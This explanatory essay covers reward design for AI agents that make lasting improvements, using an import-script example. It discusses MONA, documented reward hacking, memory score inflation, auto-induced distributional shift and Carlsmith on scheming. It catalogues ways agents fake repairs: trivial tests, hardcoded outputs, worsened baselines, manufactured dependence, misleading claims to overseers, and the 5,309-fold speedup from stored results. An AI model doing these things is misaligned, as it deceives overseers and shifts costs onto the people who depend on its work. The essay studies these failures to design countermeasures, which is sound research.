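r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over later steps j = i + 1 to T

This is the immediate reward plus the expected, discounted rewards of every later step until the episode ends at T. MONA replaces the sum with the overseer's approval:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's forecasts rather than from the rewards the plans later produced.

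For the import repair, a developer could treat each import as one step. An import without the repair takes 30 minutes and scores −30. With the repair it takes 50 minutes, and if the overseer expects the repair to save 100 minutes later, it scores −50 + 100 = 50. The repair therefore adds 80 points, which equals its contribution. The agent gets the points before the next import begins, so the developer doesn't have to assign credit across weeks of weight updates, and random variation in the 50 later import times doesn't affect the score. Single-task reward also ignores the later imports, and this method adds the overseer's approval to it.

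Theorem 3.1 in the paper identifies which later events the agent has an incentive to control. Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the agent has an incentive to control an event if a path runs from its action, through that event, to a reward that training counts. Under ordinary training, this includes every later state and reward in the episode, but MONA limits it to the state the action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. While repairing the script, the agent would therefore gain nothing by also making the timer run slow on the thirtieth import, unless the overseer approved of that too.

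The theorem covers only what training rewards. A step that looks good to the overseer may still happen to set up a hack, and something other than reward may have given the agent goals that extend beyond the episode.

### What the overseer may look at

The approval can come from many sources, but it must not depend on what the action turns out to cause. Farquhar and colleagues suggest hand-written rules, human ratings, models trained on such ratings, and even research projects on an action's likely effects. The overseer may also read the agent's explanation, although this gives the agent more opportunity to win a high score through persuasion. For the repair, an overseer could study the new code, the log of past imports and the company's plans for the file format, but not the times of the later imports.

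They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for the approval | What it would mean for the import repair |
|---|---|
| Overseer's forecast, assuming the overseer finishes the work | Expected saving if staff ran the later imports themselves |
| Overseer's forecast, assuming the agent carries on | Expected saving if the agent runs them |
| Forecast by a stronger predictor | The saving that traders in a prediction market expect |
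| Simulation in which the overseer finishes the work | Staff run the repaired script on copies of the later files |
| Simulation in which the agent carries on | The agent runs the repaired script on those copies |
| The real outcome | The company times the 50 real imports |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because the first rewards only plans that the overseer could complete, and judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out. A prediction market is riskier because traders might foresee that the agent will find a way to shorten the recorded times, and bid up the repair regardless of how the agent does it.

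Most measurements used to credit lasting improvements belong near the bottom of the table. Holdouts, replayed tasks and a surrogate based on the first five imports all rely on observed outcomes. The fifth method creates almost the same incentives as ordinary training if its copy of the company's systems is perfect. If the copy is imperfect, the agent at least gains nothing from exploiting features that exist only in the real systems.

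### Tests that are too easy

Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment was a two-step programming task. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, read a problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

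The researchers trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same scores. Only ordinary training let the code score influence how the agent wrote tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote code that sorted its input. The length penalty probably encouraged the ordinary agent's approach, since code that does nothing is shorter. Later in training, the ordinary agent switched to code that returned a constant. Ordinary agents had higher measured scores than the MONA agents but did worse on hidden, high-quality tests.

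Scoring each step separately was not enough to prevent the trick, since the ordinary agent had the same step-by-step scores and still learned it. The MONA agents also tried the trick during training, but the training did not reinforce it.

It is less obvious why the MONA agents ended up writing good tests, since a trivial test can also be correct. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, who led the experiment, about this. Lindner thought the scoring model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If the scoring model had rated trivial and thorough tests equally, the outcome would have depended on the agent's existing tendencies.

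MONA also does not prevent hacks that take place within a single step. In the second step, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. They argue that such hacks are easier to catch because the agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer within one step. But if the step is an entire import, the agent still has many ways to do so.

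The experiment is strong evidence that cutting the link to later rewards can remove this kind of hack. In the other two environments, a simulated loan office and a small grid world where the agent can block a camera, ordinary training also led to multi-step hacking and MONA did not. The experiment is much weaker evidence that overseers can forecast lasting benefit, because the scoring model only had to judge whether a test was correct, which is easier than estimating what a repair will save over 50 imports.

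### How accurate the forecasts must be

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast A equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the ordinary objective. If A instead reflects how an expert would continue, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at each step it picks the best action by the expert's estimate, even if the expert would not have thought of that action.

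To test worse forecasts, the researchers added random errors to the approval in the grid world. The agent did the task properly more often when the forecasts were better. With large errors, it needed to count the real rewards from several steps ahead instead of one, but it still did well without cheating over a range of step counts. The number of steps has to be large enough to make up for bad forecasts but too small to make the hack worthwhile. The researchers could find this range because they knew what the hack was, while a company would have to guess.

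For the import script, such a mixture might count the measured times of the next five imports and use approval for the other 45. That would catch a repair that fails immediately, but also give the agent a stake in those five imports.

A rough forecast is enough to decide whether to repair the script at all, because any predicted saving above 20 minutes gives the right answer. If the overseer thinks there is an even chance that the company will drop the file format after eight imports, the expected saving is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 16 = 58 minutes, which is still a net gain of 38 minutes. Choosing among several possible repairs requires more accuracy, and an overseer who consistently overrates elegant code will train an agent to spend its time on making code elegant.

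Overseers that are trained models have had little success so far. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repackaged the grid-world experiment and confirmed the original contrast from its released data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact forecasts with classifiers trained to predict intended and cheating behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

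That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. An agent that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from them.

### When the approval depends on outcomes

Basing approval on outcomes can bring reward hacking back even if training remains short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in their loan office experiment, where the agent summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The agent is not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but in the invented data nationality predicts the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

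The researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the agent's model, which decided on the loan, and used the resulting reward as approval instead of having a model rate the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. The agent no longer benefited from coordinating with its own future decisions, but it had learned to steer the frozen model.

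Replaying imports to set the reward for a repair has the same weakness. If the replay counts only minutes, a script that skips difficult rows will score very well. An overseer who reads the code, and has no timings to sway them, may well object to the script.

### What overseers miss

The main argument for rewarding observed outcomes is that overseers do not recognise every good idea. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have had difficulty learning that move.

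Suppose the import agent changes the order in which the script reads its files, for reasons the overseer cannot follow, and each import becomes 5 minutes faster. The overseer expects no benefit, so the change scores 20 points less than doing nothing. A reward based on the 50 later imports would have credited it with 230 minutes. Failing to reward such improvements probably matters more for speeding up code than for notes, tests and documentation, which are of little use if nobody can understand them.

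Farquhar and colleagues accepted the loss because the same restriction blocks harmful strategies that nobody understands. They meant MONA for agents whose reward hacks developers could no longer expect to detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

Outcomes also contain information that no overseer has. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which trains models to forecast real events, argues that a model used as a judge re-examines information the forecaster already had and may repeat its mistakes, whereas the event itself provides new evidence. If neither the agent nor the overseer knows that the company is about to drop the file format, the overseer's assessment won't account for it.

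But that new evidence can also make the reward less fair to a good decision. According to *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), feedback based only on results doesn't separate what happened from whether the agent could have anticipated it. If the format disappears unexpectedly after eight imports, the repair loses 4 minutes. An outcome-based reward would penalise the repair even though it was sensible at the time, while approval would still reward it.

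Developers can use past outcomes to improve the overseer without rewarding the agent for its own results. If last year's savings were on average half of what the overseer predicted, developers can halve this year's predictions. Using records of repairs made by people is safer than using records of the agent's repairs, because an agent that had distorted its earlier results could otherwise influence its later approval.

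### Winning approval by persuasion

Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, which it may do by misleading the overseer. Filan raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that an overseer's approval is a judgement of an imagined future, which the overseer can get wrong. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the opening paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines a finished book that sells well, without realising that it would be propaganda for AI, and approves the paragraph. Training one step at a time then rewards the start of a long, harmful plan.

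Lindner defends MONA by arguing that a hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest plan, and that the first steps of most hacks look odd. This is plausible for an agent that begins by disabling a camera, but less reassuring for one that describes a careless patch as a thorough repair, because careless patches look ordinary.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that rewarding immediate impressions encourages misleading claims. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, who could learn the features of three products only by asking. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge the conversation as soon as it ends. Their ratings depend on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example,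 the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before the rater scores the chatbot. After the shopper decides what to buy, a model simulates what happens next, so the rater knows, for instance, whether the television met the shopper's requirement. In training, a language model played both the shopper and the rater.

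Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, who played shoppers with assigned requirements:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

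The value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with higher values the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. The first row is the most worrying for approval-based reward, because people could not tell the two chatbots apart until they learned the outcome. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MONA, because its overseer could be an expert with access to the product data instead of a shopper who knows only what the chatbot says.

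### Between forecast and outcome

Hindsight simulation lies between the two approaches. The rater sees consequences, as in outcome-based reward, but they are simulated before anything happens in the real world. Farquhar and colleagues class the problem that hindsight simulation solves as single-step hacking, and they cite their loan experiment as a warning about hindsight feedback. For future agents much more capable than people, they would rather keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with persuasion in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

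In the surrogate example, the quick patch gains speed by skipping a validation check. If the agent calls it a full repair and the overseer believes this, the overseer expects it to save 150 minutes and prefers it to the real repair. Hindsight from a simulation of the later imports would reveal the extra manual corrections, and the overseer would probably change their mind. But if the real repair drops a field that only the year-end report uses, the simulated imports would show no problem, and an overseer reading the code would be more likely to notice the missing field.

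Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the AI's incentive to mislead the user, provided the simulation's errors do not depend on what the AI said. They can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, since a television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot says about it. With an import script, however, the developer can hide the agent's description of the repair from the simulator but has to include the script itself, which the agent also wrote. The agent can then earn reward by writing a script that exploits errors in the simulation.

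## How measures of lasting benefit are gamed

An agent can exploit more than the simulator. It can raise its measured contribution by making later imports faster, but also by slowing the baseline or hiding some of the resources used. The last two are reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Researchers have documented some forms of reward hacking in AI systems, while others are only inferred from the incentive.

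### Five ways to fake a good repair

**An agent could pad its reuse counts.** If it earns a point each time an import calls a function it wrote, it can split the repaired script into five functions. Over 50 imports it then earns 250 points instead of 50, without saving any more time. The nearest documented case involves a tool the model did not write, so extending it to an agent's own functions is an inference, though a small one. A forum post by Jayjader quotes OpenAI's account of a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour after release.

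**Worsening the baseline.** Suppose the reward is the old import time minus the new one. The agent could add a 3-minute delay to the script, wait until developers have timed a few imports, and then remove the delay along with the original fault. The measured saving would rise from 2 minutes per import to 5, or from 100 minutes to 250 over 50 imports.

Agents that optimise code have a similar opportunity, because their score is usually the running time of a reference program divided by that of their own. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example in which an agent adds 50 milliseconds to the baseline and cuts the number of timing runs from ten to two. The agent reports a 5.1-fold speedup, most of which comes from these changes. The example is reconstructed from patterns that recurred across many runs. An agent could go further and break a working tool to earn credit for repairing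 it, though this is still an inference.

**Fitting the test.** This is the best-documented form of gaming. A script could recognise the 20 files that developers use for testing and load stored results for them, saving nearly half an hour on each and nothing on any other file. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), one program appeared to be 5,309 times as fast as the original because it stored and reused its previous result. On new inputs it was 20 times as fast. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that did not alter the validation tests but wrote a program that was fast mainly along the path the benchmark measured.

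An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) examined thousands of attempts by three models. It found that 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, a set of programs for graphics processors, and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, improved the visible score without improving results on held-out tasks. These figures include honest overfitting as well as deliberate tricks, but both earn the same reward.

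Changes to an agent can also raise its scores without making it better at its task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that automatically rewrote the instructions of agents reviewing contracts and code. One rewrite made an agent open every explanation with vocabulary that the judging model scored higher. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately than before.

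**Creating dependence.** The agent could make its script save the data in a format that no other program reads. If staff then needed 30 extra minutes to convert each file without the script, a removal test would show a saving of 32 minutes per import instead of 2. The database tool that Khoeurn and colleagues tested also looked indispensable because nothing else supplied the table names, but no agent had arranged that. The idea that an agent would create dependence deliberately is an inference from the incentive.

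**Moving work elsewhere.** A script that silently skips difficult rows finishes sooner, but the billing staff find the gaps later. If it saves 3 minutes of import time and takes up 10 minutes of staff time, the reward rises while the company loses 7 minutes per import. Agents have clearly sacrificed quality when a test measured it loosely. The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of agents' submissions as exploits. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result so that it passed. In one run from *InferenceBench* (2026), an agent subverted the speed measurement of a language-model server and still passed the quality check, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6. These cases suggest, but do not show, that agents would push work onto particular people because nobody measures their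 time.

Cheating rates vary greatly between models. Across the 13 models Thaman tested, mostly from 2025, the rate ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but was then trained differently, with less emphasis on reinforcement learning, cheated in 0.6% of runs. All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. A real repair is usually harder than a fake one, so a low cheating rate on easy tasks is weak evidence that an agent will make real repairs.

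Cheating can also make a measurement useless. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. But selecting agents by score does not always make them cheat more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a human-designed agent cheated on 39% of held-out programming cases, and the rate fell across successors selected only for their scores on other tasks. The experiment did not identify which changes caused the fall.

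### Why weaker rewards can be better

An agent can cause some of these failures without deception, just by putting its effort into whatever is rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why an employer may do better with a weaker bonus in such cases. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

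Suppose an agent has two tasks, running imports, which the company can measure, and looking after scripts, which it can't. The agent does some of both without a bonus, and each extra unit of effort on imports displaces k units of effort on upkeep. If measurement is exact, the best bonus per unit of import effort is

α = B₁ − k · B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of one more unit of effort on imports and on upkeep. With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1.5 and k = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.25. Without the second task it would be 1. If upkeep is worth 2 per unit, the best bonus is zero, even though the company can measure imports perfectly. Noisy measurement reduces the best bonus further when the agent dislikes risk.

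The effect is starker when the agent does not care which task it does. Suppose it will work 8 hours for a fixed wage and divide them as the company asks. The work is worth 10√(xy), where x is the hours spent on imports and y the hours spent on upkeep, so an even split is worth 40. With any bonus for imports, however small, the agent spends all 8 hours on them, and the work is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in such cases, where the unmeasured task is essential. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time.

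Holmstrom and Milgrom's closest parallel to the import script is a worker who uses a machine whose condition nobody can measure. If the employer owns the machine, a bonus for output leads the worker to neglect it, so fixed pay is better. A worker who owns the machine bears the cost of neglect, so strong incentives are safer. In fast food, managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus, while franchise holders kept at least 90% of sales. This fits the model, but other differences between the two groups could also explain it. They add that the same reasoning applies when an agent can manipulate the measure. The best bonus balances the effort wasted on manipulation against the real work it encourages.

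A fixed wage has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning, because an agent learns nothing from a reward that stays the same whatever it does. Developers can give speed a small weight and rely on whatever maintenance habits the model already has, or they can divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. One agent could run imports and be rewarded for speed, without permission to edit the script, while a second maintained scripts and was rewarded for an overseer's approval. But the first agent would then have no incentive to report the faults it found.

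Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents and argue that the problem grows with the number of tools. Each tool can be used well or badly, and so can each pair. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 20 give 210. With three checks per tool, coverage falls from 55% to 29%. But this count gives every interaction equal weight and doesn't account for the fact that one test of the final result can cover many interactions at once.

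### Agents that overrate their own memories

A measure can also become inflated without any agent trying to cheat. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save each finished task with a score for how well it went, then consult similar tasks later. In ordinary use there is often no answer key, so the agent or another model assigns the score. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The method for establishing the true answers varied, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

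Wrong memories get inflated scores, and the agent uses the most inflated ones most, a pattern Asadolahi and colleagues call the Echo Gap. They define a memory's influence as the probability that the agent retrieves it multiplied by the agent's trust in it, and calculate how much inflation increases each factor.

For retrieval, they assume that an agent picks a memory with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the stored score and a lower T favours high scores more strongly. There are W wrong memories and R right ones, and the right ones all score 1. Raising the scores of the wrong ones from 0 to b multiplies their share of retrievals by

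A = e^(b/T) · (W + R · e^(1/T)) / (W · e^(b/T) + R · e^(1/T))

This factor lies between 1 and e^(b/T). If 20 of 100 notes about imports are wrong and T is 0.5, wrong notes make up about 3% of retrievals when the agent scores notes honestly and 20%, about six times as much, when it gives every note a score of 1.

Many agents retrieve notes by similarity and ignore the score, which makes the retrieval factor 1. But if the agent sees the score, inflating it still multiplies a wrong note's influence by τ(b)/τ(0), where τ(b) is the agent's trust in a note with the inflated score b and τ(0) is its trust in a note scored 0. For example, if an agent follows notes marked correct twice as readily as notes marked wrong, inflation doubles a wrong note's influence. When the score affects both retrieval and trust, the two factors multiply.

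Those factors describe a single round. A second model adds feedback, in which wrong memories cause new errors and the agent saves some of those errors as successes. Asadolahi and colleagues measured the model's inputs on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. The model predicted that 45% of trusted memories would end up wrong with feedback and 28% without it. The actual figure was 42%.

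That comparison is weaker evidence of compounding than it seems. The 28% assumes an error rate of 32%, which the agent achieved only when it retrieved no wrong memories marked as correct. An agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. With that error rate and the same lenient grading, about 43% of the memories marked as correct would be wrong even if wrong memories caused no further errors. The error rate did rise to 61% when every retrieved memory was wrong but marked as correct, but questions that resemble past failures may just be harder. The pattern held within each of three difficulty levels, but these are fairly coarse and may not fully account for differences in difficulty.

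### When a second opinion helps

To correct the scores, Asadolahi and colleagues move each one part of the way towards a checker's score. They write the checker's error as β times the agent's own grading error plus an unrelated part. The largest share of the variation in inflation that the checker can remove is

share = (1 − β)² V_b / [(1 − β)² V_b + V_η]

where V_b is the variance of the agent's grading errors and V_η is the variance of the unrelated part. If V_η is half of V_b, a checker with independent errors (β = 0) removes 67% of the variation, one with β = 0.5 removes 33%, and one with β = 1 removes nothing. They call independence a necessary condition, which overstates the result slightly, since a checker with β between 0 and 1 still helps.

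More capable judges did not provide that independence. On 300 memories of factual questions answered by Claude Haiku 4.5, the stored scores correlated with the truth at 0.22. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised the correlation to 0.32, and averaging three models from the GPT-5.4 family gave 0.27, because the judges shared many of the agent's mistakes. A checker that looked up evidence raised it to 0.81, but the test was unusually favourable to the checker because looking up a fact is close to having the answer key.

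In the BIRD experiment, LUCID used signs of error that were easier to check. It flags a memory as wrong if its query fails, gives different results when repeated, returns nothing when the question should have an answer, or filters on a name that isn't in the question. About 90% of the memories it flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all memories. It missed many other wrong memories, but if a correct flag helps as much as a mistaken one hurts, flagging helps overall whenever more than half of the flags are right.

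| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The average gain of 2.9 points is about 44 more correct answers. It was statistically significant in both runs, but two task orders are a small sample given how much order affected other memory systems. Even uncorrected memory beat no memory by 1.6 points, so inflated scores reduced the benefit of memory but did not eliminate it. A similar check for imports would compare the number of rows in the file with the number loaded, without needing to know what the rows should contain.

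### Countermeasures and their costs

| Form of gaming | Countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Padding reuse counts | Independent check of the time saved | Extra runs with and without the tool |
| Worsening the baseline | Baseline fixed before the agent has access | Baseline goes out of date |
| Fitting the test | Evaluation tasks drawn afterwards | Fewer tasks and noisier results |
| Creating dependence | Delayed audit that tries to replace the tool | Staff time and a late result |
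| Moving costs elsewhere | Reward withdrawn if others report extra work | Slower and noisier training |

A developer can keep the baseline fixed by storing a copy of the old script where the agent can't edit it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, restoring the original settings before timing the reference program. Storing only the old script's run times is less reliable, because conditions may change between the old and new measurements. Running the old script on the new files avoids this problem, but it doubles the work and still doesn't account for repairs the maintainer would have made to the old script.

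HPCAgent-Bench draws the inputs for its final grade from a secret source that agents cannot query while they work. Wahi instead set aside some existing cases at the start. On a suite of 100 cases, scores rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for improvement and by 10.5 on the 19 held back, which suggests a real gain. Most other holdouts had only four to eight cases, so one case moved the result by 12 to 25 points.

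Restricting what agents can see and edit seems to reduce cheating with little loss of task success, though developers must first build the safeguards. Thaman moved the grader out of reach, removed unnecessary files, randomised intermediate outputs and verified each step. Together these changes cut cheating from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. No single change brought cheating below 3.8%. Wahi also recommends planting a test case that nobody can honestly pass. An agent that had found stored answers passed all 47 cases in one suite, including an impossible one that was there by accident. Without access to the answers, it passed 68.1%.

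Independent checks can also be wrong, so a check that nobody can overrule needs to be checked itself. In one of Wahi's suites, a contract that lacked required tax clauses was labelled compliant because of a data error. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Delayed audits can find problems that no test at the time of the repair would reveal. A month later, an auditor could ask the billing staff about missing rows and have another agent try to replace the script. But suppose the company audits 10% of repairs and an audit detects half of the fakes. A fake repair that earns 100 minutes of credit then has a 5% chance of losing it, which leaves an expected gain of 95 minutes. To make faking unprofitable, the company would have to add a penalty of more than 1,900 minutes for each fake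 it caught. Penalties that large and rare would make training very noisy, and a mistaken audit would severely punish an honest repair.

Withholding part of the reward until the audit is easier than taking it back afterwards, because developers cannot cleanly undo a weight update. Late rewards and penalties both face the stale-policy problem, since the policy may have changed after the agent acted. If the delayed reward does shape the agent's behaviour, the agent also gains from influencing what the auditor finds, whether by keeping the script working or by deleting the log of skipped rows.

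## Incentives that reach beyond the episode

Some rewards other than delayed audits also give an agent a reason to influence later events. If developers score the import repair together with the next 50 imports, the agent benefits when the recorded times for those imports fall, whether it changes the script, the files, the people who send them or the way the company records the time.

Suppose 5 of the 50 files come from a supplier whose files each take 40 minutes longer than the rest. The agent could drive this supplier away by sending it tedious error reports. If ordinary files replace the difficult ones, the recorded saving will be 200 minutes, twice what the repair saves.

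### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem in learning systems generally. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. For example, if a news service scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a collision warning makes crashes rarer or a repaired script makes later imports easier.

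In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, for instance because the learner is too weak to find the behaviour or because it favours another way of raising its score.

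When the agent is rewarded for each import separately, the incentives to drive away the supplier with error reports and to repair the script are both present but hidden, because no weight update connects the faster imports with the earlier actions that caused them. Passing reward back from later imports reveals both incentives.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that a learner should act on any incentive it can detect. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

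| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, so like the import repair, it gives up some reward now for more later. An agent with a discount factor above ½ should cooperate. The researchers set the factor to 0, which should make the agent ignore the next reward and defect. They counted defection as a pass because they wanted to know whether short-sighted training produces a short-sighted agent. A developer who wants repairs would hope for cooperation instead, but could use the same test to check whether the agent acts for later rewards.

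In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increases the expected error now, but makes the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner passes if it keeps predicting zero.

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The results changed with population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still short-sighted and was scored as before, but when populations were large and replacement was frequent, learners often accepted a lower score now for a higher one next.

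This follows from the rewards in the table. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting scores ½ once. At the next step it scores −½ while the cooperators score 0, so it becomes a candidate for replacement. Selection between learners can therefore favour an investment that no learner's own updates reward. Companies may select between agents in a similar way without intending to. If each department has its own import agent and the company keeps the one that had the fastest imports last month, it selects for whatever made that agent's month easy, including a supplier's departure.

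Q-learning sometimes failed even without population-based training. It keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, and with a discount factor of 0 it should learn to defect, but in 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated. The agent usually repeated its last action, so much of its defection followed defection and scored −½, while most of its cooperation followed cooperation and scored 0. Its estimates for the two actions therefore stayed about equal, although defecting always scores ½ more than cooperating after the same previous action. Judging a script from logs in which tidy suppliers are always fast is the same kind of error. Without particular starting conditions the agent always learned to defect, but with them the error persisted over 50,000 steps.

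### Context swapping

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that invests in one copy leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with replacement after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

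The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where showing a user an article made similar users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Rotation did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think rotation was unsuitable because the copies of the service become different over time, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

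This simulation has the shifts built in, so it doesn't show how much real recommenders change their users. It does suggest that the problem grows as recommenders become more capable. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training at the same accuracy when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%.

For imports, a developer could rotate agents among companies so that no agent runs imports on a script it has repaired. An agent would then gain nothing from driving away a supplier or from making a good repair, so the developer would have to reward repairs separately, perhaps with the overseer's forecasts used in MONA. Companies also differ, much as the simulated news services came to differ, so rotation could make the job harder to learn.

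Removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prevent it from happening by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive to rewarding an agent for keeping people as they are, because such an agent might resist changes that people would make for good reasons.

### Where an episode ends

Because of results like these, a developer cannot assume that an agent cares only about what the developer calls an episode. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural unit such as one game of chess or one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. An update can respond only to results that have already arrived, so if training lasts from January to July, the incentivised episode can last at most six months and may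 be much shorter.

The methods for crediting the import repair differ widely in the length of the incentivised episode. If the reward is a total over 51 imports, the episode lasts until all of them are done, perhaps several weeks. In SAGE's chains, the episode covers two tasks. With a surrogate based on the first five imports, the episode ends at the fifth, even though the surrogate predicts the saving over all 50. With MONA, the episode excludes the later imports.

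The training method can also unexpectedly extend the period that incentives cover, as Q-learning did. Carlsmith's other example is language models, which learn by predicting the next word, but whose usual design also rewards them for computing things that help with later words. He recommends studying the training process in detail and then running experiments.

### Goals that outlast the reward

A model can also come to care about events after the incentivised episode, although training never directly pushes it to. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within the ten minutes or coins over all time. If both aims lead to the same behaviour in training, the reward does not favour either one.

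Beyond-episode goals can lead to scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. In 2023, Carlsmith gave a personal estimate of about 25% for the probability of scheming in a goal-directed model that understands its own situation, is somewhat better than people at most things, and has been trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He expects shorter tasks to lower the risk.

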